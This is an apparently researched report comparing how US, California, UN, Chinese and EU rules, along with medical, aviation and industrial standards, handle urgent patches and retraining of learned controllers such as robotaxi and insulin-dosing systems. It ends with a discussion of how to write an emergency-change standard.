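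After a recall, the maker sends NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. These reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy, and the U.S. Code requires NHTSA to publish a yearly list of completion rates. Completion rates are a sensible measure for a faulty airbag, where the usual problem is that owners don't bring their cars in. But an over-the-air patch can reach every car within days, giving a completion rate of 100% even if the patch doesn't work.

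### When a US remedy fails

NHTSA can investigate whether a remedy was adequate, as it is now doing with Waymo's school-bus fix. The statute also provides three stronger measures, though Congress wrote them with workshop repairs in mind:

- If a maker does not repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price, less depreciation. Failure to do so within 60 days of the owner presenting the vehicle counts as initial evidence that the maker took too long.
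- If a remedy programme is too slow and people could be seriously hurt, NHTSA can make the maker speed it up. But it must find that more parts suppliers or more repair shops would achieve this.
- NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether the maker has met its duty to remedy the defect, and any interested person can apply for one. If the maker has not, NHTSA must order it to take specified action.

Refunds and extra repair shops do little for a robotaxi fleet. Waymo owns all the cars in its school-bus recall, so it would be refunding itself, and extra repair shops cannot speed up retraining a policy. A hearing is more useful because the resulting order could in principle require particular tests or restrict where the cars drive. A school district could apply for a hearing, but NHTSA does not have to grant it.

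The statute also allows interim measures in one narrow case. A rental company may not normally rent out a recalled car before repairing it. If the remedy isn't ready, but the recall notice describes a temporary alteration that eliminates the risk, the company may make the alteration and rent out the car, but may not sell it. The statute does not specify how to show that the alteration eliminates the risk.

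### California's permits

A company also needs a state permit to run a driverless service in California. The state adopted revised rules on 28 April 2026; some took effect immediately and others are being phased in later (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

California's rules require approval for changes to the operating scope but not for software fixes as such, so a patch that makes a car stop for school buses does not need approval. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a maker to get approval before it adds a type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restriction on the conditions in which its cars may drive. For most light vehicles, the application must include an updated safety case, a structured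 argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The maker must also have driven at least 25,000 test miles.

One item on the list may unintentionally cover interim measures. A maker needs approval to "modify" the days or hours of operation on its permit, whether the change lengthens or shortens them. The department would probably not object if a company took its cars off the road during the school run, but an explicit exemption for temporary restrictions would remove the doubt.

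The rules on privately owned driverless cars come closest to a testing requirement. Once the maker has fully validated and released a safety update, it must not let a car's automated system operate on public roads until the update is installed, but the rules do not define full validation. They prevent owners from putting off the patch for months, but are hard to reconcile with a staged rollout, in which the maker leaves the old version on most cars for a while. A maker could argue that an update is not "available" to a car until that car's stage of the rollout begins.

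The department has several ways to learn about a fault and respond:

- It receives a copy of any federal defect report on the day the maker files it.
- Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The maker must pass the notice on within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority.
- It can demand details of an incident, including the software version and what the maker has done to prevent a repeat.
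- It can limit the fleet's size, area, road types, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but can act immediately against an imminent hazard.

A maker can ask for a hearing on an immediate restriction. The department must hold the hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. To have the restriction lifted, the maker submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. The rules set no threshold for that data, so the department decides case by case whether it is convincing.

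The California DMV may also immediately suspend vehicles subject to an open federal recall of their automated driving system. A maker that declares a recall early, with only an interim measure in place, risks a suspension that it could avoid by finishing the patch first. The rule could therefore discourage prompt reporting, although the department does not have to use this power and evidently did not take all of Waymo's cars off the road during the 2026 recalls.

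### Europe and the UN regulations

In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Countries that belong to a 1958 UN agreement approve vehicles under shared technical regulations and generally accept one another's approvals. Two of these regulations have covered software since January 2021, and the EU has applied both to all new cars since July 2024.

Regulation 156 requires a vehicle maker to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a sound process for managing software updates. For each update, the maker has to work out whether the change affects any system that an authority has approved, such as steering or automated lane keeping, and record its reasons. If it affects none, the maker can release the update and keep the records for inspection. If the update could affect compliance, the maker goes back to the authority, which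 may extend the approval or require a new one. A software identification number for each relevant regulation lets an inspector check whether a car's software matches its approval.

The regulation also requires that the car be able to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state if an update fails partway through installation. This does not protect against a patch that installs correctly but makes the car brake too late.

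The manufacturer first judges what an update affects, which is difficult with a learned controller. After retraining a lane-keeping policy, the manufacturer would have to compare old and new outputs to support a claim that the approved behaviour is unaffected. That claim would be easier to defend for a local patch. Some UN regulations prescribe tests for particular driving functions, and an authority can ask for them again after a change. Those tests check whether the new version meets the standard, but not whether it fails in situations that the old version handled safely.

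Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, requires makers to monitor attacks and vulnerabilities and respond within a reasonable time, but it does not specify a number of days. At least once a year, makers must report the results to the authority and confirm that their protections still work. This makes them check past fixes, but a yearly report could come long after attackers have found a way around a patch. Regulation 156 has no separate emergency procedure, so a security fix that affects an approved system still has to go through the authority.

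### The UN regulation on automated driving

A UN forum voted in June 2026 for common rules on fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) described them as the first global regulations of their kind. Draft Regulation 185, which is for countries that use type approval, was not yet in force in early December. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

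Its approach is deliberately flexible. At a meeting in March, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A parallel Global Technical Regulation covers countries that don't use type approval, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says it calls for virtual, track and road testing, and for monitoring and reporting after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation does not prescribe a single performance measure.

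This flexibility lets a maker test an urgent patch in ways that suit the fault, instead of repeating a fixed list of tests that may be irrelevant to it. But two makers with similar faults could offer very different amounts of evidence, and an authority would have to judge each safety case individually. Much of the evidence for an urgent patch will come from simulation, and the UN groups have not settled how far to trust it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a recent workshop on virtual testing left open how to rate a simulator's credibility and what safety margins to allow for its errors.

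The US representative said in January that her country intended to publish the draft Global Technical Regulation for public comment. Even if the United States adopts the regulation, it could keep its federal system of self-certification. China's representative described a national regulation based on the same draft but with more detailed provisions.

### China's rules on over-the-air updates

China has the tightest control over updates of the three. Two government bodies, the industry ministry and the market regulator, issued a joint notice in February 2025 that took effect immediately. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law firm's account of the notice, describes four kinds of update:

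| Update | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the authorities before release |
| Changes those parameters | Obtain a permit for the change, then file |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain the permit required by the vehicle admission rules |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars |

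The technical parameters now include details of driver-assistance systems, so a patch to a learned controller could fall into more than one row. If a defect fix changes the main parameters, the maker needs a permit before resuming production.

The notice requires "sufficient" testing and verification of updates, but CMS's account of it mentions no specific required test, no faster route for emergency updates, and no limit on how often a maker may send them. Makers must have an emergency management system and be able to deal with security emergencies promptly, but this requirement does not allow them to skip any steps.

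Owners must confirm an update before it is installed, and CMS mentions no exception for urgent fixes. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars because their highway assistance might give too little warning in extreme situations, and it fixed them with an over-the-air update (Insurance Journal, 2025). If 10% of those owners had not confirmed the update, nearly 12,000 cars would have kept the fault. Under California's rule for private driverless cars, by contrast, an owner who declines the update loses the automated driving.

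These controls are mainly meant to stop makers from hiding defects, for example by fixing a dangerous fault in a routine update without disclosing it. A further draft, published in August 2025, would ban untested updates and updates used to mask faults, according to Telematics Wire's *China proposes new safety rules for smart EVs* (2025). Consultation closed that September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* (2025) lists no final version.

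China also collects data that could show whether a fix has worked. When an accident happens with driver assistance in use, the maker must report it within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt or killed. Makers' quarterly reports give the total time and distance driven with assistance on, and the number of times the system shut itself off because of a fault or because it had reached its limits. A regulator could divide the shutdowns by the distance and compare the rate before and after a patch. A proper comparison would need figures for each software version, which CMS does not list among the reports' contents.

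### Industry standards

Four published standards cover some of what the laws do not specify. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. California refers to them indirectly by requiring safety cases to follow "relevant standards and best practices" on subjects that include AI safety and cybersecurity.

- ISO 24089, published in 2023, covers software update engineering. It deals with how a company organises its updates, prepares the packages and delivers them to vehicles.
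- ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance falls short. A car-following controller that brakes late behind motorcycles is a typical example.
- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are not ready for a full standard.
- UL 4600, first published in 2020, describes what the safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It sets no pass/fail criteria for road tests and no acceptable level of risk.

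A manufacturer can use these standards to organise its evidence, but none of them sets a numerical threshold for when a particular hotfix is ready. It could follow ISO 24089 closely and still release an unsafe patch, because a sound update process does not ensure that the new behaviour is safe.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Approval before release | Evidence demanded | Provision for emergencies | Duty to check that the fix worked |
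|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal recall rules | No | Description of the defect and remedy | Maker can patch first and report later | Reports on how many vehicles have the remedy |
| California permits | Only if the operating scope changes | Safety case and test miles for a wider scope; data to lift a restriction | Immediate restriction or suspension | No general duty, but the state can demand incident data |
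| UN Regulation 156 | If the update affects an approved system | Recorded assessment of what the update affects | No separate procedure | Confirmation that the update installed correctly |
| UN Regulation 155 | Covers the vehicle type, not each patch | Risk assessment and tests of protections | Response within a reasonable time | Yearly confirmation that protections still work |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Covers the vehicle type | Safety management system and safety case | No fixed procedure in the UN meeting reports | Monitoring and reporting in service |
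| China's 2025 notice | Filing, and a permit for some changes | "Sufficient" testing and verification | Maker must be prepared, but CMS describes no faster route | Accident reports and regular usage data |
| ISO and UL standards | No | Depends on the standard | No legal force of their own | Depends on the standard |

### Speed and independent review

The argument for self-certification is that waiting for a regulator's approval leaves a known hazard on the road. California's permit rules give an idea of the possible delay, since the department has 30 working days, or six weeks, just to tell a maker whether its application is complete. In the hypothetical example from the section on test evidence, a fault causes 0.5 injuries a week, and a patch would cut this to 0.05 but has a 20% chance of adding four injuries through a regression. Delaying that patch by six weeks would lead to 2.7 more injuries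 on average, while even a reviewer who caught every regression would prevent only 0.8.

A shorter review could be worthwhile. A review that caught half of the regressions would prevent 0.4 injuries, which is more than the delay would cause if the review took less than about six days. With an interim measure that cut the old hazard to 0.2 injuries a week, the limit would be nearly three weeks. The result depends heavily on how many regressions a reviewer would find that the maker had missed, and nobody seems to have measured this. An authority that only reads the maker's test summary may find very few.

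The case for prior approval is stronger where the maker's judgement is least reliable. A company with a suspended service has a financial reason to believe that its patch works. Waymo said an update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the illegal passing continued. An independent reviewer might have asked to see the cars wait until a bus had finished boarding before accepting that claim. Most of the delay in that case came before Waymo had decided on a hotfix, so speed was not the main obstacle.

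Regulators can get much of the benefit of review without delaying the patch by letting the maker restrict the cars and install the fix at once, but requiring approval to lift the restriction. The old hazard is low while the restriction is in force, so a week of review mainly means a week of reduced service. California works this way when the state imposes the restriction. A company that restricts its own cars can lift the restriction without approval, as Waymo did when it resumed freeway driving in June 2026.

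## Rules for urgent changes to medical devices, aircraft and industrial plants

Medical devices, aircraft and industrial plants have had rules about changes for much longer than self-driving cars, and each field handles urgent changes differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a maker's retraining method and tests well in advance. Aviation regulators can order every operator to install a fix before the next flight. In factories and power stations, the plant's owner usually decides when to install a supplier's patch.

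### A retraining plan approved in advance

A device maker generally needs a new FDA application for a software change that could significantly alter the device's safety or effectiveness, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A predetermined change control plan removes that step for changes the agency has already agreed to. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan as part of an application to market the device.

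Suppose an automated insulin-dosing system receives a glucose reading every five minutes, and a neural network chooses each dose. The maker expects to retrain the network as it collects more data. Its plan might contain the following:

- Planned changes: the maker may adjust the network's weights to reduce low blood sugar overnight. It may not change the network's inputs, the largest dose or the age range of the patients.
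- Method: the plan names the patient records for training and a separate set for testing, and describes the training procedure. On the test set, at least 70% of glucose readings must lie between 70 and 180 mg/dL and fewer than 4% below 70, which are common clinical targets. The plan also describes how the maker will release the new version and inform patients.
- Impact assessment: the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. For example, smaller doses at night could leave blood sugar too high by morning.

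A new version can meet an acceptance limit on the average while doing worse for some patients. Suppose retraining reduces the average share of readings below 70 mg/dL from 3% to 2.5% across 1,000 simulated patients, but 30 patients who used to be under the 4% limit now exceed it. The new version passes a limit on the average despite these 30 negative flips. A maker can always choose to run a stricter test, but it's safer to write a limit on negative flips into the plan before anyone is under pressure to release a particular fix.

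If a fault covered by the plan then appears, the maker can retrain the model, run the agreed tests and release the fix without waiting for the FDA. The maker must still finish those tests first, so a plan that requires three months of new clinical data is too slow for an urgent fix.

### Urgent fixes that fall outside the plan

When a sleeping patient lies on a glucose sensor, the pressure can make its reading falsely low. The reading jumps back when the patient rolls over, and a badly trained network might treat the jump as a rapid rise in blood sugar and give too much insulin. The plan in the example may cover the fix if adjusting the network's weights is enough, but it doesn't cover adding a motion sensor as a new input.

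A retrained version that misses an acceptance limit is also outside the plan, even if it is much safer than the version in use. For instance, it might prevent nearly all the overdoses but keep only 69% of readings in the target range. A fix that skips part of the agreed method to save time is outside the plan too. A maker that has no plan can't get one quickly either. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the changes through a marketing application.

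Many moderate-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a software change to such a device usually needs no new 510(k) if it only strengthens security or only returns the device to its most recently cleared specification.

The second exemption suits a fix for a bug in ordinary code. It is harder to use after retraining, because the maker would have to show that the new weights corrected the faulty doses without significantly changing other doses. A local patch would make that easier to show.

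If no exemption applies, the FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of review, or 30 days for a shorter version meant for some changes to a maker's own device. Either is a long time to leave patients with a controller that overdoses them, so the maker would need an interim measure, such as telling patients to switch off automatic dosing. If a correction reduces a risk to health, the maker must also report it to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. This reporting rule does not require the maker to wait for permission.

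### Security patches for medical devices

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It has applied to new marketing applications since March 2023. The maker must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities. It must patch known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle whose length it can justify. It must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

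MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* notes that failing to comply is a prohibited act under the statute. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance also recommends designing devices so that makers can deploy patches promptly.

FDA guidance from 2016 on devices already in use gives time limits in days, which the statute does not. If a vulnerability poses an uncontrolled risk, the maker should tell customers and identify interim protections within 30 days, then validate and distribute a fix within 60. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the usual reporting duty if the maker meets these limits and belongs to a group that shares information about threats, and nobody is known to have died or been seriously harmed.

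Routine security patches generally need no approval before release, but this exemption covers only changes made solely for security. Replacing a weak encryption library clearly qualifies. Retraining the dosing network to resist forged sensor readings may not, because it can also change doses for patients who are not under attack. The maker would probably need either FDA review or a plan that already includes this kind of retraining.

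### An aircraft fix required before the next flight

An airworthiness directive is a legal order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. In an emergency, the regulator can issue one without the usual public consultation.

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 briefly pitched down without a command from the crew. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive to address a weakness that a software update had introduced into the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. Airlines had to replace the affected version of the computer, L104, with version L103+ before an aircraft's next flight after 29 November. An aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done.

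ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that the directive affected around 6,000 aircraft. On newer ones, the fix essentially reversed a recent software update and took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft apparently needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US version of the order, estimates that about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need the work, which would take three hours per aircraft. The order took effect for owners as soon as they received it, and the FAA invited comments afterwards.

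The regulators acted on only a preliminary assessment by Airbus, which identified the computer's malfunction as a possible contributing factor. But in the worst case, an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure, and an approved earlier version of the software was available, so nobody had to write and test new code urgently.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July, after a two-week consultation in April. It kept the original requirement, clarified which computers it covered and allowed airlines to install other suitable versions.

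The A320 computer runs conventional software, but regulators could issue the same kind of order for a learned controller if it had a safe earlier version. If every version had the fault, regulators would have to ground the aircraft or ban use of the controller until the maker had an approved replacement.

### Tracing the effects of a change

DO-178C is the main standard for showing that aircraft software is dependable enough. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. When developers change approved software, they carry out a change impact analysis, in which they trace the change through the requirements, code and tests and check whether it affects, for example, timing, memory or the data that other parts receive. They then verify everything affected again.

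Suppose one function implements a requirement that limits how fast a control surface can move. Engineers who change the limit can find that function, the functions that use its output and the tests for each. They don't need to retest the cabin-pressure display if they can show that it doesn't depend on any of those functions.

This method depends on links that a neural network lacks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Retraining could therefore affect every requirement the network helps to meet. Unless the maker can narrow down the effects by comparing old and new outputs or proving that some are unchanged, the cautious course is to verify the whole network again.

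Structural coverage, a common check on tests, also stops being useful for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, so low coverage in ordinary code reveals branches that no test has reached. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A maker could therefore report full coverage of a retrained controller after one test and know almost nothing about how it behaves.

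Under EASA's guidance, a change to the onboard hardware or software that runs a model requires an impact analysis, even if the model's weights stay the same. The earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically. This matters for an urgent fix that includes a new processor or a compressed version of the network.

### Aviation's unfinished rules for trained models

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard to fill these gaps, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. According to the draft slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first edition covers only supervised models that are trained offline and don't adapt in use. It goes no higher than level C, where a failure could significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload but shouldn't be hazardous or catastrophic. The A320's elevator computer would be well outside those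 limits. The car-following controllers described earlier would also be excluded, even if they were used in aircraft, because they were trained by reinforcement learning.

The draft treats a deployed model as software that either qualifies or does not, though it can qualify with known problems on record. This implies that a maker can retrain a model on the ground and submit it as a new version, but that the model can't correct a fault by learning in flight.

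In August 2025, the two bodies were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, which lists it as a draft. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

EASA's own rules are at a similar stage. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

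In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The comment period closed in August. Concept papers are guidance rather than law.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It advised regulators to ask about change management and software version control, among other things, but described no faster procedure for urgent retraining. Both EASA and its US counterpart are starting with lower-risk uses of AI. One early US project is a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions.

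### Patching a plant that cannot easily stop

A chemical plant may run for years between planned shutdowns, and restarting a computer in the middle of a reaction can be dangerous. IEC 62443-2-3, a widely used technical report on patching industrial control systems, therefore gives the plant's owner a large part in testing. The supplier should test whether a patch is compatible with its product, and the owner should then test it for the particular plant before authorising installation. A patch might pass the supplier's tests but disable a 15-year-old sensor card that only one customer still uses.

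NIST SP 800-82, the US standards institute's guide to securing industrial systems, similarly advises owners to test patches away from the live process where they can and to install them during planned outages. If a patch has to wait, owners should protect the system in other ways, such as by cutting its connection to the office network.

Both documents mainly cover security patches to conventional software. Their tests would show whether a patched computer still starts, communicates and runs its programs. A retrained furnace controller could pass these tests and still let the temperature swing more widely each hour. Its owner would also need to test it in a closed loop with a simulated furnace that has worn valves and slow sensors like those in the real plant.

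Staged rollouts are also harder in industrial plants. A carmaker can try a patch on 100 nearly identical cars, but a supplier may have only 12 furnaces to control, each with different equipment. Success in the first three is weak evidence that the patch will work in the fourth, so the owner may have to run it in shadow mode at each site before letting it act.

### Deadlines on the North American grid

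Owners of important computer systems on the North American power grid must follow standards known as CIP, and regulators can fine them for violations. CIP-007 requires them to check at least every 35 days for new security patches that apply to their systems. Within another 35 days, they must install each patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in another way.

If a supplier releases a patch the day after an owner's check, nearly 35 days may pass before the owner assesses it and 35 more before the next deadline. After about 70 days, the owner could have a plan but no patch installed. Delaying the patch can be the right decision if restarting the system would endanger the power supply, but a weakness that attackers are already using needs a much faster response than the rule requires.

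CIP-010 requires the owner to work out which security controls a change could affect and check afterwards that they still work. For the most critical systems, mainly large control centres, the owner must also test the change first where technically feasible. The owner may skip this advance test in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of injury or an imminent equipment failure.

These tests check protections such as passwords and closed network ports, so a learned controller that balances batteries against demand could pass them after a patch and still destabilise the local grid. CIP-007's 35-day deadline applies only to security patches, so it doesn't cover a retraining that corrects unsafe behaviour without closing a security hole.

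In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other national agencies published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. Unlike the CIP standards, the guidance directly addresses trained models, including the risk that their performance will drift as a plant changes. The agencies advise owners to test AI systems before letting them affect live operations, keep people responsible for safety and be able to keep operating if the AI fails. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark for a retrained model, but a plant that can already run without its learned controller can do so as an interim measure.

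### When a change counts as a new product in the EU

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, among other uses. The maker must assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose.

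For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the maker specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's plan, although the Act gives less detail about what the maker should specify. An unplanned safety retraining is harder to classify. It might restore compliance but weaken the controller's accuracy or robustness elsewhere, and the definition makes no exception for emergencies.

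The European Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on the term, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The office has time to publish them because EU lawmakers have agreed to move the high-risk rules to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028.

Systems already on the market by then will generally stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If regulators treat a large retraining as a design change, an urgent repair could bring an old controller under the Act. A maker might then prefer a smaller repair or none, so the guidelines would be more useful if they covered safety patches explicitly.

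The AI Act applies to aircraft separately, through aviation law, and EASA drew up its 2025 proposal partly in response to the Act's requirements.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products such as industrial controllers and home batteries, but excludes most cars, medical devices and certified aircraft, which have their own rules. Since September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions.

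The two kinds of update are easy to separate when the flaw is in the network software, but harder when it is in the policy. For example, retraining a battery controller to resist false readings may also change when it charges. The maker can at least leave out unrelated retraining.

### How the demands compare

| Rule | Before release | What can wait | Written with retraining in mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
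| FDA change control plan | Advance approval, then a pass in the agreed tests | Nothing further to submit for covered changes | Yes |
| Section 524B and FDA security policy | Validation by the maker, usually without FDA approval | Less serious vulnerabilities, until the regular cycle | No |
| Emergency airworthiness directive | An approved fix or earlier version | Public comment and fuller instructions | No |
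| DO-178C | Impact analysis and new verification of affected parts | Tests of parts shown to be unaffected | No |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Qualification of the fixed model | Known problems that the approval allows | Partly, for offline supervised training |
| IEC 62443-2-3 and NIST SP 800-82 | Tests by the supplier and the owner | Installation, if other protections are in place | No |
| CIP-007 and CIP-010 | Review of affected security controls, with advance tests for critical systems | Installation, under a dated plan | No |
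| CISA and partners' AI guidance | Tests before live use, as advice | No deadlines | Partly, through its advice on drift |
| EU AI Act, from late 2027 or 2028 | New assessment after a substantial modification | A new assessment, if the maker planned the change | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | A prompt security update | Changes to functions | No |

The two rules that deal most directly with retraining both favour makers who planned for it. A maker can predict that it will sometimes need to retrain on new failures, with the inputs, dose limits and patient group unchanged, even if it cannot predict the specific faults. If the FDA approves this general kind of repair at the start, the maker of an insulin system could use it for many unforeseen faults. But the more general the description, the harder it is for the FDA to judge whether the agreed tests would catch a dangerous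 change.

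## Writing an emergency-change standard

Under existing rules, the manufacturer decides most of the tests that an urgent patch to a learned controller must pass. A company or regulator that wants a firmer standard will have to write one. It can borrow from the written procedures that IT departments have long had for emergency changes.

### How standards are made

Committees of experts write most technical standards, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Employees of Airbus and Thales chair the EUROCAE group that is drafting ED-324, the aviation standard for trained models. SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) list industry, public authorities and universities as contributors. Manufacturers know the subject well, but they will also have to follow the standard. ULSE (2025), which develops UL standards, caps any one interest group at 50% of a committee and aims for 33%. A committee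 on emergency changes would also need members who bear the risk, such as patients or school districts, and somebody would probably have to pay for their time.

Readers often help pay for standards too. ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), costs €127 before tax. NIST is publicly funded and gives its guidance away, but it too relies on industry for advice. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) thank reviewers from Microsoft and from Tenable, which sells tools for finding unpatched software.

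An amendment to ISO 24089 took just over a year. Work began on 24 July 2023 and a draft followed in January 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024). ISO published the final text, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering — Amendment 1* (2024), on 25 July 2024.

Other standards have taken much more or much less time. The committee behind ED-324 dates from 2019 and published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a list of agreed terms in 2024. EUROCAE planned to publish the standard by the end of 2025, but it is still a draft. NIST released draft security controls for software patches on 22 July 2025 and the final version 36 days later, according to its *News and Updates*. NIST's *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025) announced a two-week public comment period. NIST was revising an existing catalogue, while the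 aviation committee first had to agree on what the problems were. A body that needs a standard quickly should therefore try to amend one that people already follow.

Regulators can act faster after an accident. EASA ordered the A320 software fix 29 days after the JetBlue incident, and California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving took effect two days after three cars entered closed lanes. Each order addressed a single fault, but a general order can also affect organisations it does not name. CISA's June 2026 directive on patching deadlines binds only federal agencies, but six days later FedRAMP (2026), which vets cloud services for the US government, announced it would require matching rules by 7 December.

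A maker's own safety board can change its procedure at a single meeting, but outsiders may never learn what the procedure is. Waymo's recall reports, for example, give almost no detail about the tests behind its boards' decisions.

### Emergency changes in ordinary IT

NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) divides a routine change into nine steps. Staff request the change, record it, check whether it needs approval, analyse its effect on security, test it, get it approved, install it, verify the result and close the request. In an emergency, they may do some of these steps after installation, but may not skip them.

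A change control board normally approves the change. Two members may be enough for a simple, low-impact system, while an organisation may require at least three for a high-impact one. At least one reviewer must be independent of whoever requested the change. A supplier can advise the board without having a vote.

When there is no time for the usual process, staff can follow the organisation's prewritten emergency instructions and install a change before the board reviews it. Some kinds of change, such as suppliers' security patches, can have standing approval, but staff must still test and document them before installation.

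The board reviews the emergency change as soon as practical afterwards, and staff complete the analysis and testing they skipped. They keep the previous version in case they need to restore it. The request stays open until someone confirms that the change was installed without problems. *Emergency Modifications*, older guidance for US bank examiners, treats backups and a procedure for reversing the change as critical when staff cannot thoroughly test the change first. In 2025 NIST added a control that requires organisations to find the cause of a failed update and carry out a plan to deal with it.

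Souppaya and Scarfone recommend running an emergency patch on a few machines for a few minutes to a few hours, then installing it on the rest over the following hours or days. If no patch exists yet, the organisation can switch off a feature or isolate the affected machines. It should then set and enforce dates for installing the eventual patch and removing the temporary measure. Souppaya and Scarfone advise making these plans before a flaw appears, because organisations don't have time to assess each new flaw from scratch.

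### Why learned controllers need different rules

Testing after release can work in an office because a bad patch usually wastes working time, and staff can restore a backup. Souppaya and Scarfone argue that disruption from patching is largely controllable, while disruption from an attack is not. But if a patched car brakes too late and hits someone, a rollback cannot undo the injury. If a maker releases a patch to 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day and delays one test for three days, the cars will drive for 300,000 hours before anyone knows the result.

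A safer rule is to postpone a test only while the controller stays out of the situations the test covers. Tests on wet roads can wait if the patched cars do not drive in the rain. The maker then has a reason to finish the tests, because it cannot lift the restriction until the controller passes. Tests of ordinary braking and steering can never wait, because every trip requires both.

A trial lasting a few hours is also weaker evidence for a controller. It can show that the patch is not corrupted and does not stop the software from running, which is all that Souppaya and Scarfone expect of it. But 100 cars driving continuously for two hours accumulate only 200 hours of driving, in which a fault that occurs once per 10,000 hours would have about a 2% chance of appearing.

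Standing approval for retraining as a type of change is risky because retraining can alter any of the controller's behaviour. An organisation can instead approve a retraining method and the tests the retrained controller must pass, as the FDA does with change control plans.

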